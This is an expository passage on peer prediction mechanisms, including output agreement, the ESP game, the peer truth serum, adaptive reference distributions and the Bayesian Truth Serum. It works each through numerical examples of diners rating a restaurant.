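Stochastic relevance is also sufficient if the designer knows the prior. The designer can use the peer prediction method, but score the forecast implied by a participant's report against everyone else's reports jointly rather than one peer's. Each signal leads to a different belief about the others' signals taken together, so when the others are honest, only reporting her true signal produces the forecast that maximises her expected score.

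Zhang and Chen consider stochastic relevance a weak requirement that most real situations probably meet. That seems right, but a population can barely meet it. If the counts in the good restaurant were (10, 30) instead of (1, 3), the two beliefs about a peer's bad meal would be 11/41 and 10/41, or about 0.27 and 0.24. With the quadratic rule, an honest diner's advantage would shrink from 0.08 to about 0.0012. To give her the same incentive, the company would have to multiply its payments by about 67.

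Zhang and Chen left open whether any mechanism could succeed in every population that satisfies stochastic relevance when the designer doesn't know the prior. Their own knowledge-free mechanism, which also asks for predictions, works for a slightly smaller set of populations.

### What paying for agreement can elicit

Designers often pay people just for giving matching answers, a scheme von Ahn and Dabbish named output agreement. Waggoner and Chen's general version gives two people the same question and pays both more the closer their answers are. For example, a company could have two listeners transcribe the same speech and pay each a fixed sum minus the number of edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, without needing to know anything about the listeners.

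Paying a dollar for a match makes diners lie about bad meals, as we saw earlier. Waggoner and Chen show that such a payment instead elicits common knowledge, meaning what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on. Suppose two people see a picture of a woodcock, and only one of them can recognise the species. They have common knowledge that the picture shows a bird, so "bird" is the answer they can both rely on. In the model, the common-knowledge partition is the finest division of the possible states into groups that both players can always identify.

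The result holds for any question with one correct answer for each belief, as long as the payment falls strictly with the distance between the two answers. There is then a strict equilibrium in which both players give the answer that is correct given only common knowledge. Both can work out this answer, and each expects the other to give it, so any other answer earns less. Waggoner and Chen treat these answers as less specific, not as lies, in the way that someone who knows the date is 2 August can truthfully answer "August" or "summer".

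They also show that no mechanism can guarantee more specific answers in every population. The proof again uses an expert whose peers know only what is common knowledge. But a designer who can rule out such populations may do much better. In the good restaurant, any combination of good and bad meals is possible, so nothing about a particular visit is common knowledge between two diners. Output agreement guarantees an equilibrium in which everyone writes "good", the likelier answer under the prior. Peer prediction, which uses the prior, gets an honest report of every meal.

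### Reasoning that ends in the wrong answer

Players may not arrive at the common-knowledge answer. In an example by Waggoner and Chen, two players each say whether A or B is more likely, and each earns 1 if their answers match.

| State | Probability | Value | What player 1 learns | What player 2 learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | A | state 1 | state 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 0.35 | B | state 2 or 3 | state 1 or 2 |
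| 3 | 0.25 | B | state 2 or 3 | state 3 |

Player 1 always knows the value. If player 2 learns "state 1 or 2", she gives A a probability of 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53, so her honest answer is A. In state 3, her honest answer is B.

Suppose player 1 has learned "state 2 or 3" and expects player 2 to be honest. Player 1 knows that the value is B, but he gives state 2 a probability of 0.35/0.60, or 0.58, and player 2 will say A in that state. Player 1 therefore does better by saying A, so he now says A in every state. Player 2's best reply is also to say A in every state. In state 3, both players say A even though both know that the value is B. The common-knowledge answer is B, which has a probability of 0.60. Both players always saying B would also be an equilibrium, but reasoning from honest answers does not lead to it.

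Waggoner and Chen prove that when players report numerical averages, repeated best replies always converge to the common-knowledge average. Suppose A is 0, B is 1, and the players report the expected value, with a payment that falls with the squared difference between their reports. Player 1 starts by reporting 0 in state 1 and 1 otherwise. After he best-responds to player 2's best reply, his two reports become 0.47 and 0.69, and after another round they are 0.57 and 0.62. The common-knowledge average here is 0.6, so both players end up reporting 0.6 in every state, and the designer learns nothing about which state occurred.

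Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, describe a similar slide with signals on a continuous scale. Students grade essays as "high" or "low" and earn a reward if their grades match. The teacher asks them to write "high" if their impression is above 0.1, where the average is 0. A student whose impression is 0.11 believes there is only a 0.48 chance that a peer's impression is above 0.1, so she writes "low". If students near the cut-off all do this, the effective cut-off rises, which gives the next group the same reason to switch, until everyone writes "low".

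### The ESP game

The best-known output agreement scheme is the ESP game. Von Ahn and Dabbish introduced this online game in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) to collect labels for images. It pairs strangers at random, shows both the same image and gives them points as soon as they have typed the same word. The players can't communicate, and nobody asks them to describe the image. In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. To check the labels' quality, von Ahn and Dabbish showed 15 people the first six labels for each of 20 images. On average, these people would have used 5.1 of the six to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it.

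In the ESP Game, the first labels that players agreed on were often very general, such as "man" or "picture", so the game banned words that earlier pairs had agreed on. Agreement on such general labels fits the common-knowledge result, since most people can recognise a dog or a car and expect others to do so. The equilibrium analysis in Jain and Parkes's *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* also supports the observation that players coordinate on low-effort words.

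Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, point out that a player who recognises an oak gains little by typing "oak", because her partner is much more likely to type "tree" or "green". They wrote a program that guessed the next label from the off-limits words alone, without using the image. It could use patterns such as the fact that 68% of images labelled "clouds" were also labelled "sky". The program matched its human partner on 69% of 1,335 images, and on 81% of the 1,105 that had at least one off-limits word. This implies that it matched on only about one in ten of the others. So the picture mattered for the first label, but much less once there were off-limits words to guess from.

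Robertson and colleagues suggest awarding more points for less predictable labels. This would reward two botanists for agreeing on "oak", but it would not help a botanist whose partner knows only "tree".

### Questions that only an expert can answer

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, ask which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but an expert knows it is Maine. If she is paid for matching other people's answers, she does better to write "Florida".

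Effort creates the same problem. In another of their examples, careful readers judge an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time, while people who check only its writing style judge the style correctly 90% of the time. Two careful readers therefore agree on 58% of essays, and two style-checkers on 82%. If everyone else checks only style, a careful reader matches her peer about 60% of the time and could raise this to 82% by also checking only style, which takes less work.

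Waggoner and Chen suggest choosing the group well, because experts have more common knowledge than strangers do. Von Ahn and Dabbish had proposed a similar idea, "theme rooms", for their game. Random players would label a photograph of a professor "man", while students at the same university might type the professor's name. This approach requires the designer to identify the experts before seeing their answers.

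A designer who knows the prior can sometimes make honesty strictly best for everyone in a crowd where only some people are experts. Suppose one diner in a hundred is a fishmonger. The company pays 75 cents for "can't tell" and 100 dollars for "fresh" or "frozen" if a peer writes the same. A fishmonger expects a dollar for the truth, since one peer in a hundred is also a fishmonger. Any other diner expects 50 cents from guessing, so she writes "can't tell" and takes the 75 cents. Everyone has a strict reason to be honest, at least if they care only about average pay, but only when the share of fishmongers is between 0.75% and 1.5%. Below that range the fishmongers write "can't tell", and above it the other diners guess.

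Experts often know what less expert people believe. A careful grader, for example, can estimate the grade that a hasty one would give. Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanisms let participants report these less informed answers alongside their own, and pay more for information that is harder to obtain. For a single question, the designer must still know how the different levels of information are related. By Zhang and Chen's theorem, somebody else must also hold information related to the expert's. If nobody does, the designer has to check some of the answers itself.

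## How much must a designer assume to pay for an answer alone?

The impossibility theorems rule out a payment table that works in every population, but a company only needs one that works for its own diners. If it knows its restaurant's prior, it can write a truthful table, provided one diner's meal gives information about another's. Most companies know something about their diners' beliefs but not the exact prior. Whether that is enough depends on the range of beliefs under which a single table stays truthful.

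### How a payment table divides up beliefs

With two possible answers, a payment table is strictly truthful exactly when diners who had a bad meal believe the chance that their peer had a bad meal is above the table's switching point, and diners who had a good meal believe it is below. The good restaurant's table switches at 0.3, so it also works when those two beliefs are 0.9 and 0.1. Diners can disagree about the kitchen, as long as each one's belief is on the correct side of 0.3.

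With more answers, each signal must lead to a belief inside that signal's region. Frongillo and Witkowski (2017), in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, draw the three-answer case as a triangle. If the company asks whether the service was slow, normal or fast, every possible belief about a peer is a point in the triangle, and each corner represents certainty that the peer got one kind of service.

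These regions form a power diagram, and a short calculation shows why. Take the row of payments for one report, which lists what the diner would get for each report her peer might make, and treat it as the coordinates of a point v. If her belief is p, the squared distance between p and v is

Σ p² − 2·Σ p·v + Σ v².

The sum in the middle, Σ p·v, is the expected payment for that report. If we give the point a weight of Σ v² and subtract it from the squared distance, we get Σ p² minus twice the expected payment. Since Σ p² doesn't depend on her report, the report with the highest expected payment is the one whose point has the smallest adjusted distance. A power diagram assigns each location to the point with the smallest adjusted distance in the same way. The calculation also works in reverse, so every power diagram comes from some payment table.

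If a report is best under two beliefs, it is also best under any mixture of them, because expected payments are averages. The beliefs under which a given report is best must therefore form a convex region. A designer can use this to check whether an assumption about beliefs could support a truthful table.

The borders must also be straight and fit together. If "slow" had a single straight border, with "normal" and "fast" side by side behind it, the borders would form a T. All three answers would then have to earn the same all along that line, so the border between "normal" and "fast" could not branch off from it. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) gives a linear program that checks a proposed division for such problems, and *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) extends the geometry to several questions.

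Frongillo and Witkowski prove that if the regions fill the triangle and all meet at one point inside it, essentially only one table produces them. The designer can still multiply every payment by a positive number or add an amount that depends only on the peer's report, but neither change affects anyone's best answer.

The same is true with two answers, so the good restaurant's payment table has a simpler equivalent. Its payments were 0.28 and 0.68 for reporting 0, and −0.28 and 0.92 for reporting 1. Subtracting the smaller payment in each column from both entries, then dividing everything by 0.56, gives a table that pays a dollar when two diners agree on "bad", 43 cents when they agree on "good", and nothing when they disagree.

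Frongillo and Witkowski prove that this recipe gives the strongest reward for effort of any table with the same regions and payments between zero and one dollar. A diner who pays attention earns 3.6 cents more on average than one who always writes "good". Moving the switching point from 0.3 to 0.25 would raise this to 5 cents, but the switching point would then be only 0.05 from the belief of diners who ate well, so a smaller mistake about their beliefs would make the table pay them more for a false answer.

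### When people expect others to agree with them

The simplest table pays a dollar for any match, so the designer needs no numbers. It is truthful if each person thinks her own answer is the most likely one among her peers, which Radanovic and Faltings call the self-dominant condition. Their example is a group of people in one restaurant who each count the customers. If people are as likely to overcount as to undercount, each person's own count is her best guess at what the others counted.

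The condition fails at the good restaurant, where a diner who ate badly still expects her peer to have eaten well. It can also fail because of a tie. Suppose the diners' beliefs about service follow a Dirichlet prior with counts of 2 for slow, 2 for normal and 1 for fast, the numbers from an example by Jurca and Faltings. A diner who had fast service then gives each answer a probability of 1/3. Her belief is at the centre of the triangle, where the three regions of the matching table meet, so she expects 33 cents whatever she writes.

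Comparisons suit this kind of payment better than ratings. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluators who rank a set of items, such as reviewers ranking conference submissions. The mechanism pays each evaluator according to how many pairs of items she puts in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. If reviewers instead marked each submission "acceptable" or not, a reviewer who expected her peers to accept nearly everything would do best to accept a weak paper too. In a ranking, she has no advance reason to expect her peers to favor either of two papers, so if she prefers A to B, she has no reason to think that most others prefer B.

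Chen and colleagues call this assumption Bayesian stochastic order consistency. Under it, every ordering of the items' qualities is equally likely before anyone looks at them. Evaluators perceive all items in the same way, and are more likely to perceive two items in their true order than in reverse. Some evaluators' judgement may be noisier than others'. Several standard models of ranking satisfy the assumption, including one by Thurstone in which each evaluator sees every item's true quality plus random noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, two evaluators put a given pair in the same order two-thirds of the time.

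Under this assumption, an honest ranking maximises the average payment. It is also best for people who dislike risk because, for any amount, an honest evaluator is at least as likely to earn that much as one who misreports. The assumption is less plausible when items have reputations. A diner who preferred an unknown café to a famous restaurant may well expect most people to disagree with her, and then paying for agreement gives her a reason to hide her opinion.

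A ranking also captures less than the evaluator knows, since she may have a detailed impression of every paper. With "high" and "low" grades, that extra detail can make a matching payment untruthful even when it looks truthful. In the essay example from the previous section, the average impression is 0 and the teacher set the cut-off for "high" at 0.1. Monroe and co-authors calculate that a student who knew only that her impression counted as "high" would see a 0.64 chance that her peer's did too. For "low", the chance is 0.69. Both exceed a half, so the self-dominant condition seems to hold.

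But the student knows her exact impression, and if it is just above the cut-off, she does better to write "low". Monroe and co-authors prove that, if beliefs vary continuously with impressions, a cut-off can be an equilibrium only if a student exactly at the cut-off thinks her peer is equally likely to be above or below it. In their example, only a cut-off of exactly 0 meets this condition, and even that equilibrium is unstable, because any small error pushes students towards all writing the same grade.

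### Knowing only how common each answer is

The peer truth serum is a matching payment that corrects for some answers being more common than others. The designer chooses a reference distribution P over the answers and pays 1/P(x) when two people both report x, so matching on an answer that is rare under P pays more. Suppose the answers are 0 and 1, and a diner believes her peer will report 0 with probability q. She expects to earn q/P(0) from reporting 0 and (1 − q)/P(1) from reporting 1, so reporting 0 is better for her exactly when q is larger than P(0).

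At the good restaurant, the peer truth serum is therefore truthful if P(0) lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and only then.

| Reference share P(0) | Pay for a match on "bad" | Pay for a match on "good" | After a bad meal: "bad" / "good" | After a good meal: "bad" / "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6.67 | 1.18 | **2.67** / 0.71 | **1.33** / 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 1.33 | **1.60** / 0.80 | 0.80 / **1.07** |
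| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 / **1.20** | 0.40 / **1.60** |

The last two columns give the diner's expected payments for each report. With equal weights, every match pays the same and everyone writes "good". If the designer assumes too low a share of bad meals, the reward for agreeing on "bad" is so large that everyone writes "bad".

The middle row uses the true share of bad meals, and the self-predicting condition guarantees that this works. By Bayes' rule, when participants share a prior, hearing that a peer holds y makes x more likely by the same factor as hearing that a peer holds x makes y more likely:

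P(y | x)/P(y) = P(x | y)/P(x).

If the reference shares are the true ones, the left side is the expected payment to a person with signal x who reports y. Under the self-predicting condition, P(x | y) is smaller than P(x | x), so this payment is less than P(x | x)/P(x), the expected payment for reporting honestly. The argument holds for any number of answers. In the service example, the true shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so a match pays 2.50 on "slow" or "normal" and 5.00 on "fast". The diner with fast service, who was indifferent before, now expects 1.67 from writing "fast" and 0.83 from either of the other answers.

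Peer prediction needs the joint distribution of two diners' signals, but here the company needs only the share of each answer. A payment based on the true shares still works when the counts behind the good restaurant grow from (1, 3) to (4, 12), a change that made the original table fail. It also works at the restaurant where 60% of meals are bad, if the company sets P(0) to 0.6. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the company has to change the reference distribution when the population changes.

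Faltings, Radanovic and Jurca state in *Eliciting Truthful Information with the Peer Truth Serum* that any truthful scheme that relies on the self-predicting condition alone must have this form. Frongillo and Witkowski describe the designer's assumption more precisely. For a given reference distribution P, the peer truth serum is the only table that works for everyone whose belief divided by P is highest for her own answer. Another method, shadowing, also uses P but works for everyone whose belief minus P is highest for her own answer.

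These assumptions are identical with two answers but can conflict with three. In an example by Frongillo and Witkowski, the reference shares are 1%, 4% and 95%, and a person's belief is 2%, 1% and 97%. The first answer's share has doubled, so the peer truth serum makes it her best report. The third answer's share has risen by two percentage points, compared with one for the first, so shadowing makes the third her best report. Both are reasonable guesses about what such a person saw, and a designer can't tell from one peer's report which is right.

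The peer truth serum also changes how the essay graders report, but it does not let the teacher control the cut-off. Suppose P matches the actual shares of the two grades and the cut-off is 0.1. About 52.8% of impressions then count as "low". A student exactly at the cut-off thinks her peer has only a 51.6% chance of writing "low", so she prefers to write "high", as do students just below the cut-off. The cut-off falls until it reaches the average, where it stays. Monroe and co-authors find the same pattern in a mechanism that compares answers across many questions. It often has a single useful cut-off, which depends on how impressions are distributed and not on what the teacher asks for. They suggest that the designer ask for three grades and convert them into two.

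### Leaving room for error in the prior

A company that has only an approximate estimate of the whole prior can choose payments that tolerate errors in it. The natural choice is the quadratic rule, which puts the switching point halfway between the two estimated beliefs. Frongillo and Witkowski prove that no other payment table tolerates larger errors, measured by Euclidean distance. At the good restaurant, each estimated belief can be off by any amount less than 0.1.

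Despite such errors, a diner still expects to earn more by being honest, but by a smaller margin. The gain from honesty is proportional to the distance between her belief and the switching point. If her belief may be 0.05 closer to that point than the company thinks, the gain may be only half as large, so the company must double its payments to outweigh the same bribe or friendship with the owner. For an error of 0.09 it must pay ten times the original amount, and for an error of 0.1 no amount is enough.

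Jurca and Faltings, in *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, show that when payments have no such room, a small difference between a buyer's beliefs and the designer's assumptions can make lying more profitable than honesty. In their example, a product is good with probability 0.8. Buyers have a good experience with 90% of good products and 20% of bad ones, and a false review is worth 5% of the price to its writer. The cheapest truthful payments are 8.3% of the price for a match on "high quality" and 15% for a match on "low quality". Suppose a buyer thinks the product is good with probability 0.82. After a bad experience, she estimates that the next buyer has a 0.45 chance of a good experience, while the designer assumed 0.43. Lying then earns her 8.7% of the price and honesty 8.2%.

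Asking buyers to state their priors as well does not solve the problem if they do so after using the product. The same buyer could claim that her prior probability of the product being good was only 0.11. If the payments were based on that claim, a false "high quality" report would earn her 17.6% of the price, about twice what she would earn by reporting honestly.

Jurca and Faltings therefore computed the cheapest payments that keep buyers truthful across a range of priors, in 2,000 randomly generated problems. Allowing buyers' priors to differ from the designer's by up to 10% raised the average cost about tenfold. That figure probably overstates the cost of robustness, because the method required the payments to keep buyers honest even under combinations of beliefs that could not occur together.

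*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* gives a general bound on the extra payment, which grows roughly in proportion to the error when errors are small. The guarantee holds only for errors up to a threshold. In the paper's example, two people label pictures as cats or tigers. Each is right 90% of the time, and looking at a picture costs them 0.1. The cheapest payment is 5/32 for agreement and −5/32 for disagreement, which gives an honest labeller exactly 0.1 on average. If the labellers are right only 80% of the time, they expect about 0.056, so they have no reason to look. A payment of 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement works for any accuracy above about 66%, but costs 0.64 per label if the accuracy is 90%.

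The same paper describes a way to reduce this cost over time. The principal first buys correct labels for a limited number of tasks and pays people for matching them. It uses these people's reports to estimate how their answers are related, then switches to peer payments with a margin for error, which it narrows as more reports improve the estimate. With high probability, everyone has an incentive to be honest throughout, and the total overpayment grows only with the square root of the number of tasks, up to logarithmic factors. The scheme needs some verified answers at the start, so it can't be used for questions that nobody can ever check. It also assumes that people care only about their pay in the current round and that their skills don't change.

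### Accepting some false reports

A designer who knows nothing about the prior can't make everyone report honestly, but may still learn the right average. Jurca and Faltings's "helpful reporting" uses the peer truth serum with a public running tally as the reference distribution. When the tally is far from what people expect, they misreport, but their false reports push it towards their expectations. Once the tally is close enough, honest reporting becomes their best reply.

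At the good restaurant, suppose the company starts the tally with one "bad" and one "good". The reference share is 0.5, so a match pays 2 on either answer and everyone writes "good". After two diners, the tally is one "bad" to three "good". The share of "bad" is then 0.25, which lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so honesty becomes the best reply. It remains so in this example because later diners read the honest reports and revise their expectations in the same way as the tally. In other cases the tally and the diners' expectations can diverge again, and Jurca and Faltings argue that another run of false reports will then bring them back together. They prove that the tally converges to the true shares in the long run.

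Convergence is slow, because people learn only from the rounds in which others were honest. The incentive also weakens with time. As the diners' counts grow from (1, 3) to (10, 30), the gain from honesty after a good meal falls from 27 cents to about 3. Jurca and Faltings suggest reducing the payments as answers accumulate, since each new answer adds less information, but that would weaken the incentive further. Their scheme is also open to collusion, since any group that agrees on one answer collects the payment for a match.

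*Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2017) removes the need for participants to learn from one another. Instead, the mechanism learns by trying out different reference distributions. At the good restaurant, a reference share below 0.2 makes everyone write "bad", a share between 0.2 and 0.4 makes everyone honest, and a share above 0.4 makes everyone write "good". The mechanism isn't given these boundaries, but it can tell the ranges apart because honest diners disagree with one another more often than diners who all write the same thing.

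Suppose a quarter of the meals are bad and one report in ten is random. Two reports then differ about 40% of the time when the other diners are honest, and about 10% of the time when they all lie in the same direction. The mechanism only measures this disagreement and still pays for matches, since paying for disagreement would be a bad idea.

Finding the best reference share is then a bandit problem, named after a gambler trying to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate share is a machine, and the amount of disagreement is its payout. The mechanism pays one small group of diners at a time using one candidate. It favours candidates that have produced a lot of disagreement so far, but also retries those it has rarely used, in case their early results were bad luck.

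Radanovic and Faltings prove that this scheme, the adaptive peer truth serum, has an equilibrium in which the expected number of dishonest reports is of order log n, where n is the number of participants. Doubling the number of diners adds a roughly constant number of dishonest reports, so their share goes to zero as n grows. They also prove that no mechanism that asks only for answers can do better without more knowledge of the prior. Two payment tables can each be truthful in a population where the other fails. Because reports are partly random, no finite number of them shows for certain which table is right. The mechanism has to keep testing both, and a classic result by Lai and Robbins implies that it will use the wrong one at least on the order of log n times.

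The designer still needs a lower bound on the width of the honest range, because one of the candidates has to fall within it. At the good restaurant the range is 0.2 wide, so nine candidates from 0.1 to 0.9 are enough. With counts of (10, 30) the range is about 0.024 wide, and the designer would need around forty candidates.

The proof also assumes that participants share the same beliefs and that random reports don't favour any answer. If a tenth of the diners wrote "bad" regardless of the payments, the honest phase might no longer produce the most disagreement. Radanovic and Faltings give modified measures for this case and for groups that switch between phases gradually. The theorem describes one of several equilibria. If every diner always wrote "good", nobody would gain by changing her answer, and the mechanism would rate all the candidates equally.

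Mechanisms that also ask each participant to predict the others' answers collect n extra reports, while the adaptive peer truth serum accepts about log n false ones.

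## Can participants' predictions about each other replace the prior?

Participants' predictions about each other can reveal the prior to a designer who doesn't know it. Most of these models assume that participants know the prior, so a company can ask each diner whether her meal was good or bad and what share of the other diners will write "bad". At the good restaurant, a diner who ate badly forecasts 0.4 and one who ate well forecasts 0.2. These two forecasts determine the whole prior for a pair of diners. If b is the share of bad meals, then b = 0.4·b + 0.2·(1 − b), so b is 0.25, and the share of pairs who both ate badly is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10.

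Honest forecasts are easy to pay for, because the company can grade each one against a peer's report with a strictly proper scoring rule.

Using forecasts also avoids the proof that ruled out payments based on answers alone. That proof used two diners who ate at different restaurants and had different meals, but held the same beliefs about everyone else's meals. They expect to see different forecasts, 1/2 or 1/3 at the restaurant with counts of (2, 3) and 2/3 or 1/2 at the one with counts of (3, 2). If payments depend on the forecasts, the same formula can therefore treat the two diners differently.

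### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Dražen Prelec of MIT turned this idea into a payment formula in 2004 and called it the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person picks an answer k and forecasts the share of people, yⱼ, who will pick each possible answer j. The company then computes two numbers for every answer: x̄ⱼ, the fraction of people who picked it, and ȳⱼ, the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts for it. (Taking a geometric mean amounts to averaging the logarithms.) Each person receives the sum of two scores:

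information score = log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

prediction score = Σⱼ x̄ⱼ · log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

The information score is positive if a participant's answer is more common than participants predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose a very large crowd eats at the good restaurant and 40% of them report a bad meal. Those diners forecast that a fraction 0.4 of the crowd would report "bad" and the rest forecast 0.2, so the geometric mean of the forecasts is 0.264. "Bad" was more common than the crowd forecast, so reporting it earns log(0.4/0.264) = 0.42. "Good" was less common than forecast, at 60% instead of 71%, so reporting it earns −0.17. The diners who ate well also lose 0.10 for their inaccurate forecast, while those who ate badly lose nothing because their forecast happened to be exactly right.

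A diner doesn't know what the share will be, so she averages over her posterior. After a bad meal, she expects an information score of 0.25 for writing "bad" and −0.25 for writing "good". After a good meal, she expects 0.03 for "good" and −0.61 for "bad". *Beyond the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Zhang, 2013) explains that a person expects her own answer to be surprisingly common because people with other signals will forecast too low a share for it.

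Bayes' rule turns this intuition into a proof. Let ω stand for the true shares of all the answers in the crowd, and pick a random peer, whose signal is j. The peer's forecast for answer k is P(k | j), and

ωₖ / P(k | j) = P(ω | j, k) / P(ω | j).

The left side is the ratio inside the information score, measured against this one peer's forecast. On the right, the numerator is the probability that someone who knew both signals, j and k, would assign to the true shares. The denominator is the probability that the peer assigned to them, which the diner can't affect. After we take logarithms, the diner receives a logarithmic score for the forecast of someone who holds both her reported signal and the peer's. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, so she does best by reporting her true signal. Averaging these logarithms over all peers gives the geometric mean in the formula.

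The forecasts also help people who know something that most others don't. *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) describes a survey that asked Americans whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but 67% said yes. Respondents had forecast 77% on average, so "no" was surprisingly common, at 33% against a forecast of 23%. A payment for matching other respondents' answers would push a well-informed respondent towards "yes". When forecasts are also collected, she can answer "no" and forecast that most people will say "yes".

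### How large is a large crowd?

The proof requires the observed fractions to equal the true shares, which only an infinite crowd guarantees. Prelec's version for finite groups compares each person with a group that excludes her and one other participant, and it adds one imaginary report of each answer to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With three people and two possible answers, each fraction comes from a single real report and can only be 1/3 or 2/3.

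*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014, revised from a 2012 paper) shows that this version fails with three people. In its example, an honest participant expects to score −0.45, while one who misreports her signal expects 0.30. This version also fails at the good restaurant.

| Average information score | After a bad meal: "bad" / "good" | After a good meal: "bad" / "good" |
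|---|---|---|
| Very large crowd | **0.25** / −0.25 | −0.61 / **0.03** |
| Three diners | **0.51** / −0.34 | **0.51** / −0.26 |

With three diners, the imaginary reports make "bad" look surprisingly common no matter how good anyone's meal was, so everyone writes "bad". A diner who had a good meal prefers to answer honestly once there are ten diners. If the restaurant's counts were (10, 30) instead of (1, 3), it would take about 26 diners. The company can't work out how many diners it needs, because that depends on the prior.

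Even then, the forecasts are slightly off. With ten diners, one who ate well and truly believes the "bad" fraction is 0.2 expects it to be (8 × 0.2 + 1)/10 = 0.26 once the imaginary reports are included, so she does better to forecast 0.26. In a large crowd the scores add up to zero, so some people would owe money. A company can cover ordinary losses by adding a fixed fee, but someone who forecasts zero for an answer that then occurs has an infinitely negative score, which no fee can cover.

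### When must the pay be logarithmic?

Cvitanić and colleagues asked whether a mechanism that works for every prior could use a payment rule that isn't logarithmic. They started from an old result about a single forecaster whose pay F depends only on the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes outcome i has probability pᵢ and reports qᵢ, her expected pay is Σ pᵢ·F(qᵢ). At her best report, she gains nothing by moving a little probability from one outcome to another, so pᵢ·F′(qᵢ) must be the same for every outcome. Honesty is best only if this holds at q = p. With three or more outcomes, p·F′(p) must then be the same number for every probability p, which makes F a multiple of log p plus a constant.

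In a survey, the "outcome" is the true make-up of the population, and each signal implies a probability for it. Cvitanić and colleagues assume that, when everybody plays honestly, a person's pay depends only on the probabilities that her signal and the other signals gave to the true make-up, and on how common the signals are. They call this posterior locality. They add two technical conditions. The payment must be smooth enough to expand as a Taylor series. And when two people's probabilities change together, the effect on the gap between their payments must not depend on a third person's probability. If there are at least three possible make-ups, honest people's pay must then be logarithmic, and if payments sum to zero it is

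λ · (log of own probability − average log probability in the population).

The Bayesian Truth Serum gives a higher score to participants who thought the actual distribution of answers more likely. Suppose 40% of meals at the good restaurant turn out to be bad. A diner who had a bad meal thought this share twice as likely as a diner who had a good one did, so their total scores, 0.42 and −0.28, differ by log 2.

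Without the technical conditions, other payments can also make honesty strictly best under every prior. With three signals, let p be a person's own probability for the true make-up and q and r those of people with the other two signals. Cvitanić and colleagues show that K·log p + p⁴ − 2p³(q + r) − 6p(qr² + q²r) has this property if K is large enough. This payment satisfies locality but not the condition about the third person. Under locality alone, anyone whose signal gave the true make-up a higher probability must still earn more.

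So the theorem applies only when the designer also wants the payments to identify experts of a particular kind, and it leaves room for detail-free mechanisms that aren't logarithmic. In an election poll, the person who best anticipated the distribution of votes is plausibly the best-informed. But in a survey of economists about inflation, as Cvitanić and colleagues point out, the person who best anticipates her colleagues' answers need not best anticipate inflation. A designer who cares only about honesty can drop locality, as the mechanisms for small groups do.

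Since the diners know the prior, the company could more bluntly ask each of them to state all of it and harshly penalise anyone whose statement differs from the others'. Cvitanić and colleagues consider this unworkable. Most people's statements would differ somewhere, so the company would penalise nearly everyone. Even a full posterior is a lot to ask for, because a diner would have to say how likely it is that 0–10% of diners ate badly, that 10–20% did, and so on, whereas under the Bayesian Truth Serum she gives one number.

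### Three people and two answers

Witkowski and Parkes's robust Bayesian Truth Serum uses the same two questions but works with any group of three or more, as long as there are only two possible answers. To pay a diner, the company takes a second diner's forecast for "bad" and raises it if the first diner answered "bad" or lowers it if she answered "good". The size of the shift, δ, is the smaller of the forecast and one minus the forecast. The company then scores the shifted forecast, y, against a third diner's answer with a quadratic rule, which pays 2y − y² if that answer is "bad" and 1 − y² if it is "good". The first diner also receives a score for her own forecast under the same rule.

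| Her own meal | Second diner's meal and forecast | Chance that the third diner ate badly, given both meals | Shifted forecast if she writes "bad" | Shifted forecast if she writes "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad, 0.4 | 0.50 | **0.8** | 0 |
| Bad | Good, 0.2 | 0.33 | **0.4** | 0 |
| Good | Bad, 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.8 | **0** |
| Good | Good, 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.4 | **0** |

Under the quadratic rule, a forecast earns more on average the closer it is to the true probability, so she wants the shifted forecast to be as close as possible to the probability in the third column. In every row, the honest answer brings it closer. After a bad meal, she expects on average 0.73 for honesty and 0.60 for lying. After a good meal, she expects 0.80 for honesty and 0.76 for lying.

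This result holds in general. The second diner's forecast uses one signal, and the true probability in the third column uses two. Adding a bad meal to what the second diner knows raises the probability, and adding a good meal lowers it. The second diner's forecast therefore always lies strictly between the two probabilities that the first diner's meal could lead to. In the table, 0.4 lies between 0.33 and 0.50, and 0.2 lies between 0.17 and 0.33. The two shifted forecasts are equally far from the second diner's, one on each side, so the one produced by an honest report is always nearer the true probability. The logarithmic rule would not work here because it doesn't always favour the nearer forecast.

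The gain from honesty in each row is 4·δ times the distance between the second diner's forecast and the true probability, so a larger shift δ gives a stronger incentive. An earlier technical report by Witkowski and Parkes shifted the forecasts half as far, which would halve every gain.

The mechanism is strictly truthful under every prior in which people draw their signals independently from the same uncertain shares and both signals are always possible. The total payment lies between 0 and 2, even if someone forecasts zero, so nobody owes money. A poll can also pay people in groups of three and publish each group's answers before the next group arrives, which the original serum doesn't allow.

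### More than two answers

When a question has three possible answers, a forecast can shift in more ways than up or down. Radanovic and Faltings replaced the shift with a payment for matching. If two people both answer x, the first receives 1/y(x), where y(x) is the second person's forecast for x. She also receives a score for her own forecast. This is the peer truth serum with a peer's forecast in place of the reference distribution.

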